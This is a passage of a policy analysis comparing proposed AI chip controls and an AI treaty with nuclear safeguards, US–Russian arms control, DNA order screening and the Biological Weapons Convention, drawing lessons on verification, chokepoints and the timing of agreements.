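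Smuggling is real but probably limited. Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024, which would be under a tenth of the country's legal stock at the end of 2025. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which is about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Smuggling on that scale matters more for an AI treaty than for trade policy, because a few thousand hidden chips would not close China's gap with America but could be enough to break a strict limit on training. A study of leading Chinese models also found numerical patterns suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which export rules have always kept out of China.

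Chinese production is the longer-term threat to the chokepoint. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying China chips would give it a reason to build a supply chain without American parts. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, makes advanced processors without ASML's best machines by printing each pattern in several passes, which is slower and wastes more chips.

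Huawei has also had help from the chokepoint companies. In 2024, analysts who took apart one of its AI processors found a part that TSMC had made, apparently for another Chinese customer. In December 2024, just before new American rules took effect, Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China. Each Huawei Ascend 910C processor uses eight stacks, so the December shipments could supply nearly 900,000 processors. Announcing a control in advance may prompt a rival to stock up before it takes effect.

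### Uranium and plutonium

Fissile material can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, the fissile isotope, and enrichment plants raise that share to about 90% for most weapons. Reactors make plutonium, which a chemical plant must separate from the used fuel. Making the material is harder than learning to design a simple bomb, so governments have concentrated on controlling the material since the 1950s.

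The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has agreements with more than 180 states to check that they use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. These checks, known as safeguards, work much like an audit. Each operator reports what it holds, and inspectors weigh, sample and measure it. For each plant they then calculate:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

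Measurements are never exact, so a yearly audit of a plant's plutonium rarely finds a difference of zero, even when nobody has stolen anything. Under international practice, a plant that separates plutonium should measure its annual throughput to within about 1%. For a plant that handles eight tonnes a year, the standard error is then 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. With a 5% false alarm rate, inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing a loss only if it is at least about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg. At such plants they therefore supplement the yearly audit with cameras, seals, frequent partial audits and a permanent presence. In 2003 a Japanese pilot plant reported that it couldn't account for 206 kg of plutonium, and later corrected the figure to 59 kg.

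Inspectors would find AI chips easier to count than nuclear material, because chips are discrete items, but would find it harder to tell what they are being used for. Uranium at 90% enrichment has few peaceful uses, while the same chips can train a weather model or a dangerous AI system. Chips also emit no radiation for border guards to detect.

Accounting for declared material doesn't reveal secret plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a hidden enrichment programme while the IAEA was checking its declared sites. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test dust and soil for traces of enrichment. More than 140 states have brought it into force. A government can still refuse access. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched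 to 60%, enough for around ten bombs after further enrichment. For months afterwards, the IAEA could not verify where the uranium was.

The overall record is still fairly good. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. Sastry and colleagues know of no case of nuclear terrorism and partly credit these controls, though alliances and the cost of a bomb programme surely also helped. Safeguards have achieved this even though the nuclear supply chain is less concentrated than the one for AI chips. Between 6 and 59 companies make each of the specialised goods that nuclear exporters agree to control, whereas ASML and TSMC nearly monopolise steps of the chip supply chain.

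Controls on essential inputs have a major weakness for AI that they don't have for nuclear weapons. Someone who steals a trained AI model, or downloads one that its developer has published, can skip training, the stage that needs the most chips, whereas someone who obtains a bomb design still needs the uranium.

### DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order for researchers. Those that screen orders check the customer's identity and compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Staff review any match, and can ask what the customer wants the DNA for or refuse the order. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that screens voluntarily, say they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

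That doesn't mean screening stops 80% of dangerous orders, because a determined buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen. An AI developer who could get only the 20% of chips not covered by controls might not have enough, but a terrorist needs so little DNA that one careless supplier could be enough. Laboratories can also increasingly make short pieces of DNA on their own machines, without placing an order.

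The few tests, including the *Guardian*'s purchase in 2006, have been discouraging. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple methods to disguise orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. No American law required the companies to screen orders, so this was partly a failure of policy. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins on a computer so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers improved it, the software flagged about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

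These results suggest that part of the problem is quite cheap to fix. Companies already have the software, and a government could require them to use it and send test orders to check that they do. American policy has moved slowly, though. Under a 2024 framework, federally funded scientists were told to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Even universal screening would not affect natural outbreaks, and some attackers could get a pathogen without ordering its DNA.

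### Coal, oil and gas

Governments can measure fossil fuels better than the other inputs because these fuels are taxed and traded in enormous quantities. Scientists use fuel records to estimate global carbon dioxide emissions to within about 5%. Production is also concentrated. InfluenceMap, a think tank, traced 80% of fossil fuel and cement emissions from 2016 to 2022 to 57 companies and states.

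Fossil fuels are a poor chokepoint because almost everyone depends on them. Producing bomb material is a rare activity that inspectors can look for, whereas climate change comes from ordinary activities such as driving and heating. When Arab oil producers cut supplies in 1973, the price roughly quadrupled, and importing countries responded by building up reserves and finding other suppliers. A government that restricted fuel to protect the climate would anger its own voters. But because fuel passes through a small number of refineries and ports, governments can tax it there, which makes climate policy easier to administer.

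Limits on AI chips could come to face broad opposition, as limits on fossil fuels do. At present, a limit on the largest training runs would directly affect only a few companies. But if hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on ever more AI, they will object to anything that seems to threaten the supply.

### When the few resist

Concentration makes a rule easier to enforce, but it also means that a few powerful companies and governments have a lot to lose from the rule. Nvidia lobbied for months to sell the H200 to China before Trump allowed it. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on foreign data centres could cost the company $44–62 billion in revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia, however, expects other customers to buy the chips. Campaigners for an AI treaty would be arguing against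 companies that can far outspend them.

Those who hold the input may also favour controls for their own reasons. A large developer could support rules that are expensive for smaller rivals to meet, and a government could use safety as a pretext for keeping chips from a competitor. Chinese officials already suspect America of this, and have promised countermeasures to the November rule. Sastry and four co-authors of the compute paper worked at OpenAI, which such rules would govern and might also protect from competition. Sastry and colleagues do discuss the danger at length, warning that central control of computing could help a state suppress dissent or help companies capture their regulator, and that hackers might take over a remote off-switch built into chips.

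*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a more ambitious scheme, a "pause button" that would combine limits built into chips with a global registry, licences and caps on production. The paper acknowledges that some of these parts are not ready. Whoever controlled the button could stop a dangerous training run, but could also use it to stop a rival's harmless one.

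To prevent abuse, Sastry and colleagues propose exempting consumer hardware and small clusters, limiting what inspectors can learn about customers, and reviewing the controls regularly. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would make abuse less likely but could also let one government block action against its own companies. Nuclear safeguards have a similar flaw, because the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agreement would have to avoid this flaw, because America and China would need the closest inspection and are also the most able to refuse it.

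## What nuclear arms control achieved

For most of the years between 1988 and 2020, the United States and Russia voluntarily let each other's officers inspect the weapons at their missile bases. Rivals have rarely allowed such close inspection of anything so dangerous, so people who want an AI treaty often cite this example.

### Warheads, countries and bomb material

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83%, according to the regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). America and Russia made nearly all the cuts and still hold about 86% of the total. China has about 620 warheads, and no other country has more than 370. Most governments publish little, so the estimates for the smaller arsenals could be quite inaccurate.

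Nuclear weapons have also spread more slowly than Kennedy feared. Four countries had them in 1963, when he warned that there could be 15 to 25, and nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs and then took them apart. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise never to acquire the weapons. In return, the five countries that tested one before 1967 promise to work towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

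The gap between Kennedy's figure and today's nine nuclear-armed states exaggerates what the treaty did. He was describing what might happen if nobody acted, and governments did much more than sign a treaty. America promised to defend West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to build bombs. In the 1970s it also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop their weapons programmes. The treaty did make that pressure easier to justify.

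Cooperative Threat Reduction is the clearest example of what money can do. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The US Congress created the programme that year to help the four countries secure and dismantle them. Ukraine alone had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their strategic warheads to Russia.

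American officials credit the Nunn-Lugar programme with helping to take more than 7,600 strategic warheads out of service by the early 2010s and with destroying about 900 long-range land-based missiles. It cost roughly $400 million a year, or about $8 billion over two decades, which is about $1 million per warhead. Some of that money paid for destroying chemical weapons, so the cost per warhead was lower. But Russia would have retired some of the warheads anyway, and Americans never watched Russian technicians take the warheads apart.

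Other projects removed bomb material. In 1994 American teams flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, enough for around 24 bombs at 25 kg each. Under a separate commercial deal from 1993 to 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for 20,000 bombs, and sold it to America as fuel for power stations.

Money achieved this much because the political obstacle had already gone, and a similar budget in 1983 would have bought almost nothing. Russia was nearly bankrupt and wanted help, and the three other countries had reasons to trade their weapons for money and recognition. A plan was also ready, because a group at Harvard had studied the danger of loose Soviet weapons shortly before Congress voted.

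### How inspections build trust

A government that can't see a rival's weapons tends to assume the worst and build more of its own. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Satellite photographs showed only a handful in 1961, but America still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Under an arms control treaty, governments agree on a limit, tell each other what they have, and check a sample of each other's figures. Each side then knows roughly what it faces and that serious cheating would probably be discovered before it mattered.

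The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. A total ban is easier to check than a limit because finding a single banned missile shows a violation, so inspectors don't need to know how many there are. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, visited bases at short notice, and kept a permanent post outside one factory in each country.

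The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, a longer-range missile that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so the readings differed. Inspectors could identify the missile without seeing inside it or learning how the Soviet Union designed its warheads.

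New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited strategic nuclear weapons instead of banning them. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers, including those not in use. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when they moved or changed weapons, and shared recordings from up to five missile tests a year. Each could also make 18 inspections a year, and on up to ten of these, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could keep covered.

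A small sample is enough to deter large violations. If a country secretly put extra warheads on a fraction f of its missiles, and inspectors picked n missiles at random, then:

chance of catching at least one violation = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of the missiles carried extra warheads, ten inspections would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles, and three years of inspections would have a 96% chance. If only 1% carried them, the chance after three years would be 26%, but cheating on that scale would hardly change the nuclear balance. By early 2023 the State Department had counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications under the treaty.

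The limits left out many warheads. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Russia declared 1,549 deployed strategic warheads in September 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. Kristensen and colleagues, who count the weapons stored at bomber bases, now put the figure at 1,796. Neither New START nor any earlier treaty limited Russia's short-range nuclear warheads, of which it has about 1,800.

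### How much of the fall came from treaties

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, says that agreements before New START helped to cut the world's arsenal by more than 80%. Kristensen and colleagues are more sceptical, pointing out that officials like to credit recent treaties although the great majority of the reduction happened in the 1990s. The American government has published the size of its own stockpile for most years, so the timing of its cuts can be examined more closely.

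| Years | Warheads in the American stockpile | Share of the whole fall | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1990 | 23,317 to 21,392 | 10% | INF Treaty |
| 1990–1993 | 21,392 to 11,511 | 50% | End of the cold war and unilateral cuts; START I signed but not yet in force |
| 1993–2003 | 11,511 to 10,027 | 8% | START I in force from December 1994 |
| 2003–2009 | 10,027 to 5,113 | 25% | Unilateral cuts; a 2002 treaty limited deployed warheads only |
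| 2009–2023 | 5,113 to 3,748 | 7% | New START |

Three-quarters of the fall in warheads came in two short periods when presidents chose to make cuts that no treaty required. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that America would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take those on surface ships ashore. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. The American stockpile had also fallen by a quarter between 1967 and 1986, before any treaty required anyone to destroy warheads. The 2,692 missiles eliminated under the INF Treaty could have carried about 4,000 warheads, under 6% of the world's total in 1986, and the treaty let both sides keep the warheads themselves.

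The table probably understates the effect of treaties, because they limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, and a government with fewer missiles soon needs fewer warheads in storage. START I, signed in July 1991, was shaping military plans before it took effect. Cooperative Threat Reduction also helped Russia meet its START I obligations. Bush might not have made such deep cuts in 1991 if three years of INF inspections hadn't shown that the Soviet Union would keep an agreement.

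Treaties probably did not cause most of the fall in nuclear weapons. The end of the cold war removed the reason for owning so many, and presidents on both sides cut their arsenals in response. Treaties gave each side assurance about what the other was doing. Nobody verified the cuts that both sides promised in 1991 without a treaty, so American officials still argue about whether Russia kept its promises. Under New START, each government knew to within a few warheads what the other had deployed.

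### Whether war became less likely or only smaller

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, write that arms control has "demonstrably decreased the likelihood and potential severity of armed conflict", but they don't test the claim. The long peace between nuclear powers is weak evidence for it, since luck or deterrence might also explain the peace.

Even the effect on severity is smaller than the fall in warheads suggests. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* how many people would starve if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight after a nuclear war. A war with 500 warheads of 100 kilotons would kill about 2.5 billion people through famine, and one with 4,400 such warheads would kill more than 5 billion, so nearly nine times as many warheads would cause only about twice as many deaths. The comparison is rough because the smaller war was between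 India and Pakistan and the larger one between America, Russia and their allies, and other researchers think these models produce too much smoke. America and Russia still deploy about 3,500 strategic warheads between them, and another 83% cut would reduce deaths in a nuclear war by much more than the last one did.

The chance of war depends more on which weapons remain than on how many. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. If every missile carries ten warheads, a country that fires first can destroy all 100 of its rival's missiles with 20 of its own and have 80 left, so each side has a reason to fire first in a crisis. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker would need 200 missiles and has only 100, so firing first gains nothing.

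By this reasoning, the INF Treaty may have lowered the chance of war even though it removed few warheads. America's Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets in about ten minutes, and without them Soviet leaders had longer to find out whether an alarm was false. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but it never took effect. The growth that SIPRI expects in the coming years is the more dangerous kind, because Russia would mainly put more warheads on each missile and America could add warheads to launchers it already has.

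### The end of the treaties

In 2002 America left the treaty that limited missile defences. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 over American support for Ukraine, although he promised to respect the limits. Without inspections and data from Russia, American officials had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. Early in 2025 the State Department told Congress that Russia had not gone far beyond the limits, but it couldn't confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads.

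The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if America did the same, but Trump ignored the offer and insisted that a new treaty include China (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). China refused, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller. An American official said that a treaty with only one nuclear rival was "simply inappropriate in 2026". America and Russia did agree to restore a link between their armed forces, which they had suspended in 2021.

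Talks since then have produced little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement set out no steps towards limits, but Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. The next day a Russian deputy foreign minister said there was no reason to expect formal talks soon, the state news agency Sputnik reported in *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

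The number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The increase began before arms control diplomacy started to fail. New START was in force for all nine years, but it limited only America and Russia, and much of the growth was in China. SIPRI expects the world's total, including retired warheads, to start rising soon as well.

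### Why rivals so seldom agree

Both sides in an arms race would usually be better off if both spent less, yet arms control is rare. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (*American Political Science Review*, 2020). Each side must see enough of the other's forces to verify compliance, but may then also learn where those forces are weak. If inspections good enough to catch cheating would also help an enemy attack, no treaty is safe for both sides.

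A made-up example shows how the secrets that inspections expose can block an agreement both sides want. Suppose a country gains 2 points by cheating if nobody notices and loses 3 if inspectors catch it. Inspectors must then catch more than 40% of cheating to deter it. Suppose also that the treaty saves each side 3 points of military spending, and that inspections catching a share m of cheating expose secrets worth 10 × m points. Neither side will accept inspections that catch more than 30%, so no level of inspection works. If a better instrument halves what inspectors learn by accident, the exposed secrets are worth only 5 × m points, and any level between 40% and 60% would work. The INF neutron detector was such an instrument, because it could tell the missiles apart while revealing almost nothing else.

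Coe and Vaynman find the problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the cold war. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein feared that weapons inspectors would help America attack him, and American agencies did use the inspections to gather intelligence. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had destroyed its banned weapons, and America invaded in 2003 partly because it believed the weapons still existed.

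Their theory better explains why treaties are hard to start than why New START ended. Russia and America had inspected each other's bases for nine years without either becoming noticeably more vulnerable. The treaty ended because of the war in Ukraine and China's growing arsenal.

The most ambitious nuclear proposal failed over whether international controls or disarmament should come first. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. America, the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons only after the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy its bombs first. Neither side gave in, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

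*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several blame the Baruch Plan's failure on cold war tension, concerns about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, and warn that a rival will never find such a proposal fair. Amodei's plan has the same weakness, because it would keep advanced chips out of China. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when America and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and both gained from keeping other countries from getting the bomb. America and China don't yet agree that they are equally exposed to advanced AI.

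### What carries over to AI

Hatz reports one fairly hopeful view of verification, from Mauricio Baker, who later worked on the six layers of checks for an AI treaty. In 2023 Baker studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification and argued that the difficulties with AI might be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before. Inspectors would have to concentrate on things they can check, such as chips, and researchers would have to develop the methods and institutions in advance.

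The history of negotiations supports Baker's view that preparation is valuable. START I took nine years to negotiate, from 1982 to 1991, and much of the work was on verification. New START took about one year, partly because negotiators could reuse methods that both sides already trusted and partly because political relations had improved. If secure meters in AI chips need at least five and a half years to become useful, waiting for a political agreement before starting on them would waste much of whatever time the agreement provided.

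Telling a permitted AI system from a forbidden one is harder than telling a permitted missile from a forbidden one. Hickey, cited by Hatz, concludes from the INF Treaty that inspectors need a technical way to distinguish civilian systems from military ones, or permitted systems from restricted ones. Fujimoto and Benz note that nothing like the neutron detector exists for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of models can't yet produce evidence that experts in general would accept. A limit on the computation used in training would avoid the problem, because inspectors would only have to measure how much was used. But it would also catch large harmless models and miss small dangerous ones.

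AI may make Coe and Vaynman's trade-off worse. An inspector who counts the warheads on a missile learns little about how to build one, but an inspector who reads a company's training code learns how to build the model. Chip meters that report only the amount of computation would reveal much less. That is a strong reason to prefer them, although they also show less about what a model can do.

Critics of the comparison, as Hatz summarises them, stress the differences between the two technologies. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology that governments developed and that depends on physical materials, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that companies develop, and much of it is software that is hard to detect. Governments saw what the bomb did to Hiroshima, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is. AI also changes quickly, and Fujimoto and Benz point out that it could outpace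 negotiations. They doubt that the time is right for formal limits and would start with confidence-building measures, in which governments tell each other what they are doing without promising to stop.

The speed of technical change may be the most serious of these differences for a treaty. A limit of 1,550 warheads was about as strict in 2026 as in 2010, because warhead design had barely changed. A limit on training computation would weaken every year as algorithms improved, so negotiators would have to keep revising it, and each revision would give governments another chance to withdraw.

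Hatz argues that the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI can be useful even where the technologies differ. People can borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability, learn from plans that failed, and discuss bold proposals more easily. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't make nuclear success evidence that an AI treaty would succeed. Hatz also reviewed only works that used the nuclear record to offer advice on AI, so researchers who found the comparison useless are probably under-represented.

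The timing of nuclear successes is a better guide than their number. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz covers, describe 1944 to 1951 as a brief period when governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have sounded naive. Another opening came around 1991, and that time a plan and money were ready. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a similar opening for AI in the next ten years, and that tested verification methods would raise the chance of a sound agreement during it from 10% to 40%. Preparing those methods would then raise the overall chance of an agreement from 2% to 8%, so a treaty would still be unlikely.

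## What biological weapons law and laboratory oversight achieved

Nuclear inspectors have material they can count, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons, has no inspectors. Its members last came close to appointing any in 2001. A separate set of rules, most elaborate in the United States, covers scientists who study or alter dangerous germs for peaceful purposes. Both systems deal with dual-use work and rely on people to report honestly on themselves.

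### Why the ban has no inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but not their manufacture. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans making and keeping them. Its members, now nearly 190 countries, may not hold germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Because the ban depends on purpose instead of a list of germs, it covers pathogens that nobody had imagined in 1972.

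Checking what biological equipment is used for is much harder than counting missiles, because the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. A government could also destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it within weeks. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors at the time, and American and British negotiators accepted a treaty without them, partly because they thought the weapons had little military value. President Nixon had already ended the American weapons programme in 1969, so signing required the United States to give up very little.

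A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the only formal complaint so far, in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, nominally a civilian maker of medicines. Its scientists and their military colleagues turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons, and the programme employed perhaps 60,000 people in the late 1980s. The programme also drew on public health. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Reading Russia's Silence*, the tsarist government founded a network of institutes to fight plague and cholera, and Soviet officials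 later used their expertise for military biodefence. An inspector at one of these institutes would have found plague cultures whatever the staff were using them for.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found that believable. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been during the day and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, whereas nuclear inspectors worry about losing track of 8 kg of plutonium.

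Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors. One of them, Biopreparat's former deputy head Ken Alibek, said he and his colleagues had believed America was cheating too, and that he changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in 1991. Inspections might therefore have removed one Soviet reason for violating the treaty, as well as making violations harder to hide. Russia, America and Britain agreed in 1992 to visit each other's sites, but Russia never opened its military laboratories and the visits soon stopped. American officials still say Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

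Inspectors with enough power can find a hidden biological programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations teams found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of this, and in 1995 it admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and no country would accept such inspections voluntarily.

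### The 2001 protocol and the current working group

From 1995 to 2001 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept routine visits and allow investigations of suspected cheating. America rejected it in July 2001, when the draft ran to about 210 pages. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of drug companies and of America's own defences against germ weapons. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off for arms control in general, and it is worse in biology, where a visitor can learn a technique just by looking around. America also had awkward secrets. The *New York Times* reported that September that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant for growing bacteria, both for defensive research.

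The convention had no permanent staff until 2006, when its members created a support unit of three people. In 2022 they agreed to add a fourth. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs about 2,500. The convention's members are supposed to report on their laboratories each year, but only around half do. Doubling the unit's staff would be among the cheapest doublings of effort compared here. It would probably produce more reports and better-prepared meetings, but the four new officials could not inspect anything, because members haven't given the unit that authority.

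In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. By the end of the group's ninth session, in August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close the members are to a deal. They decide by consensus, so one country can block the report over any disputed passage, and these include sanctions and limits on exports of biological technology.

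The draft would not create inspections either. Its verification passages list what later discussions might cover. The draft would set up one body to review new science and another to organise technical help for poorer countries. The ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference warned that, without agreement, "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last session under its mandate is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, and the next full review of the treaty is in 2027. CBW Events reports that some delegates already wonder privately whether the Geneva Protocol would be a better place to work on investigations of alleged use.

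### Whether the ban explains why attacks are rare

Biological attacks have been very rare since 1972. The one that harmed the most people in the United States was in 1984, when followers of the guru Rajneesh put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in Oregon. It made 751 people ill but killed no one. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, sent them, but he died before any trial, and a panel of outside scientists found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove it.

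This can't all be due to the treaty, because such attacks were rare before it existed. Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, but America, Britain and the Soviet Union all developed biological weapons over the next 25 years and apparently never used them in war. Generals had good reasons to avoid these weapons, which take days to work, depend on the wind, and may infect the attacker's own troops if the disease is contagious. A country with nuclear weapons also has little need for them.

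Terrorists have faced practical obstacles to using biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried for several years to use botulinum toxin and anthrax. It sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 but harmed nobody, because it had grown a strain used in animal vaccines. The cult later switched to sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps an attacker must complete, from having the idea to obtaining a live pathogen, testing it and spreading it. It cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials.

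Peppin and colleagues conclude that access to information is an early link in this chain, so an AI model that supplies information may not raise the risk of an attack much. That is only partly reassuring. In a hypothetical attack with five steps and a 30% chance of success at each, the whole attack has about a 0.24% chance of success (0.3⁵). An AI model that raised one step to 90% would triple that chance, though it would still be below 1%. The AI models that Peppin and colleagues reviewed are also more than two years old. In a laboratory trial in 2025, AI models did not significantly help novices, and an analysis listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* found that the models often gave wrong advice, a problem that better models could fix.

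The best argument for the treaty is that it changed what governments are willing to admit. Nuclear powers display their missiles, but no government since 1972 has openly claimed to have biological weapons. Having to hide a programme also makes it less effective. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that secrecy kept Soviet and other weapons scientists from sharing the practical know-how they needed. On this view, even a ban without inspectors makes cheating harder. The ban has probably discouraged countries that were only mildly interested, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons most. Its record also isn't a good guide to a future in which the weapons become easier to make or control.

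### How the rules for risky research changed

Scientists began regulating dangerous biology themselves. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments combining DNA from different organisms, and laboratories around the world complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, turned their conclusions into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years when the feared accidents did not happen.

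Asilomar dealt mainly with accidents. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, recommended extra review for seven kinds of experiment that could help someone make a weapon, such as making a germ more contagious or drug-resistant. The government did little about the recommendation until 2011, when Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers describing how to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people.

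An advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details, then changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full that year. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year while governments discussed it. Reviewers saw the work only after it was finished, so they could at most have restricted its publication. The American rules have changed repeatedly since then.

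| Date | American rule | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Extra review of seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed germs and toxins | Lasted until later policies replaced it |
| October 2014 | Pause in funding to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Stopped 21 projects; NIH let ten resume; ended in December 2017 |
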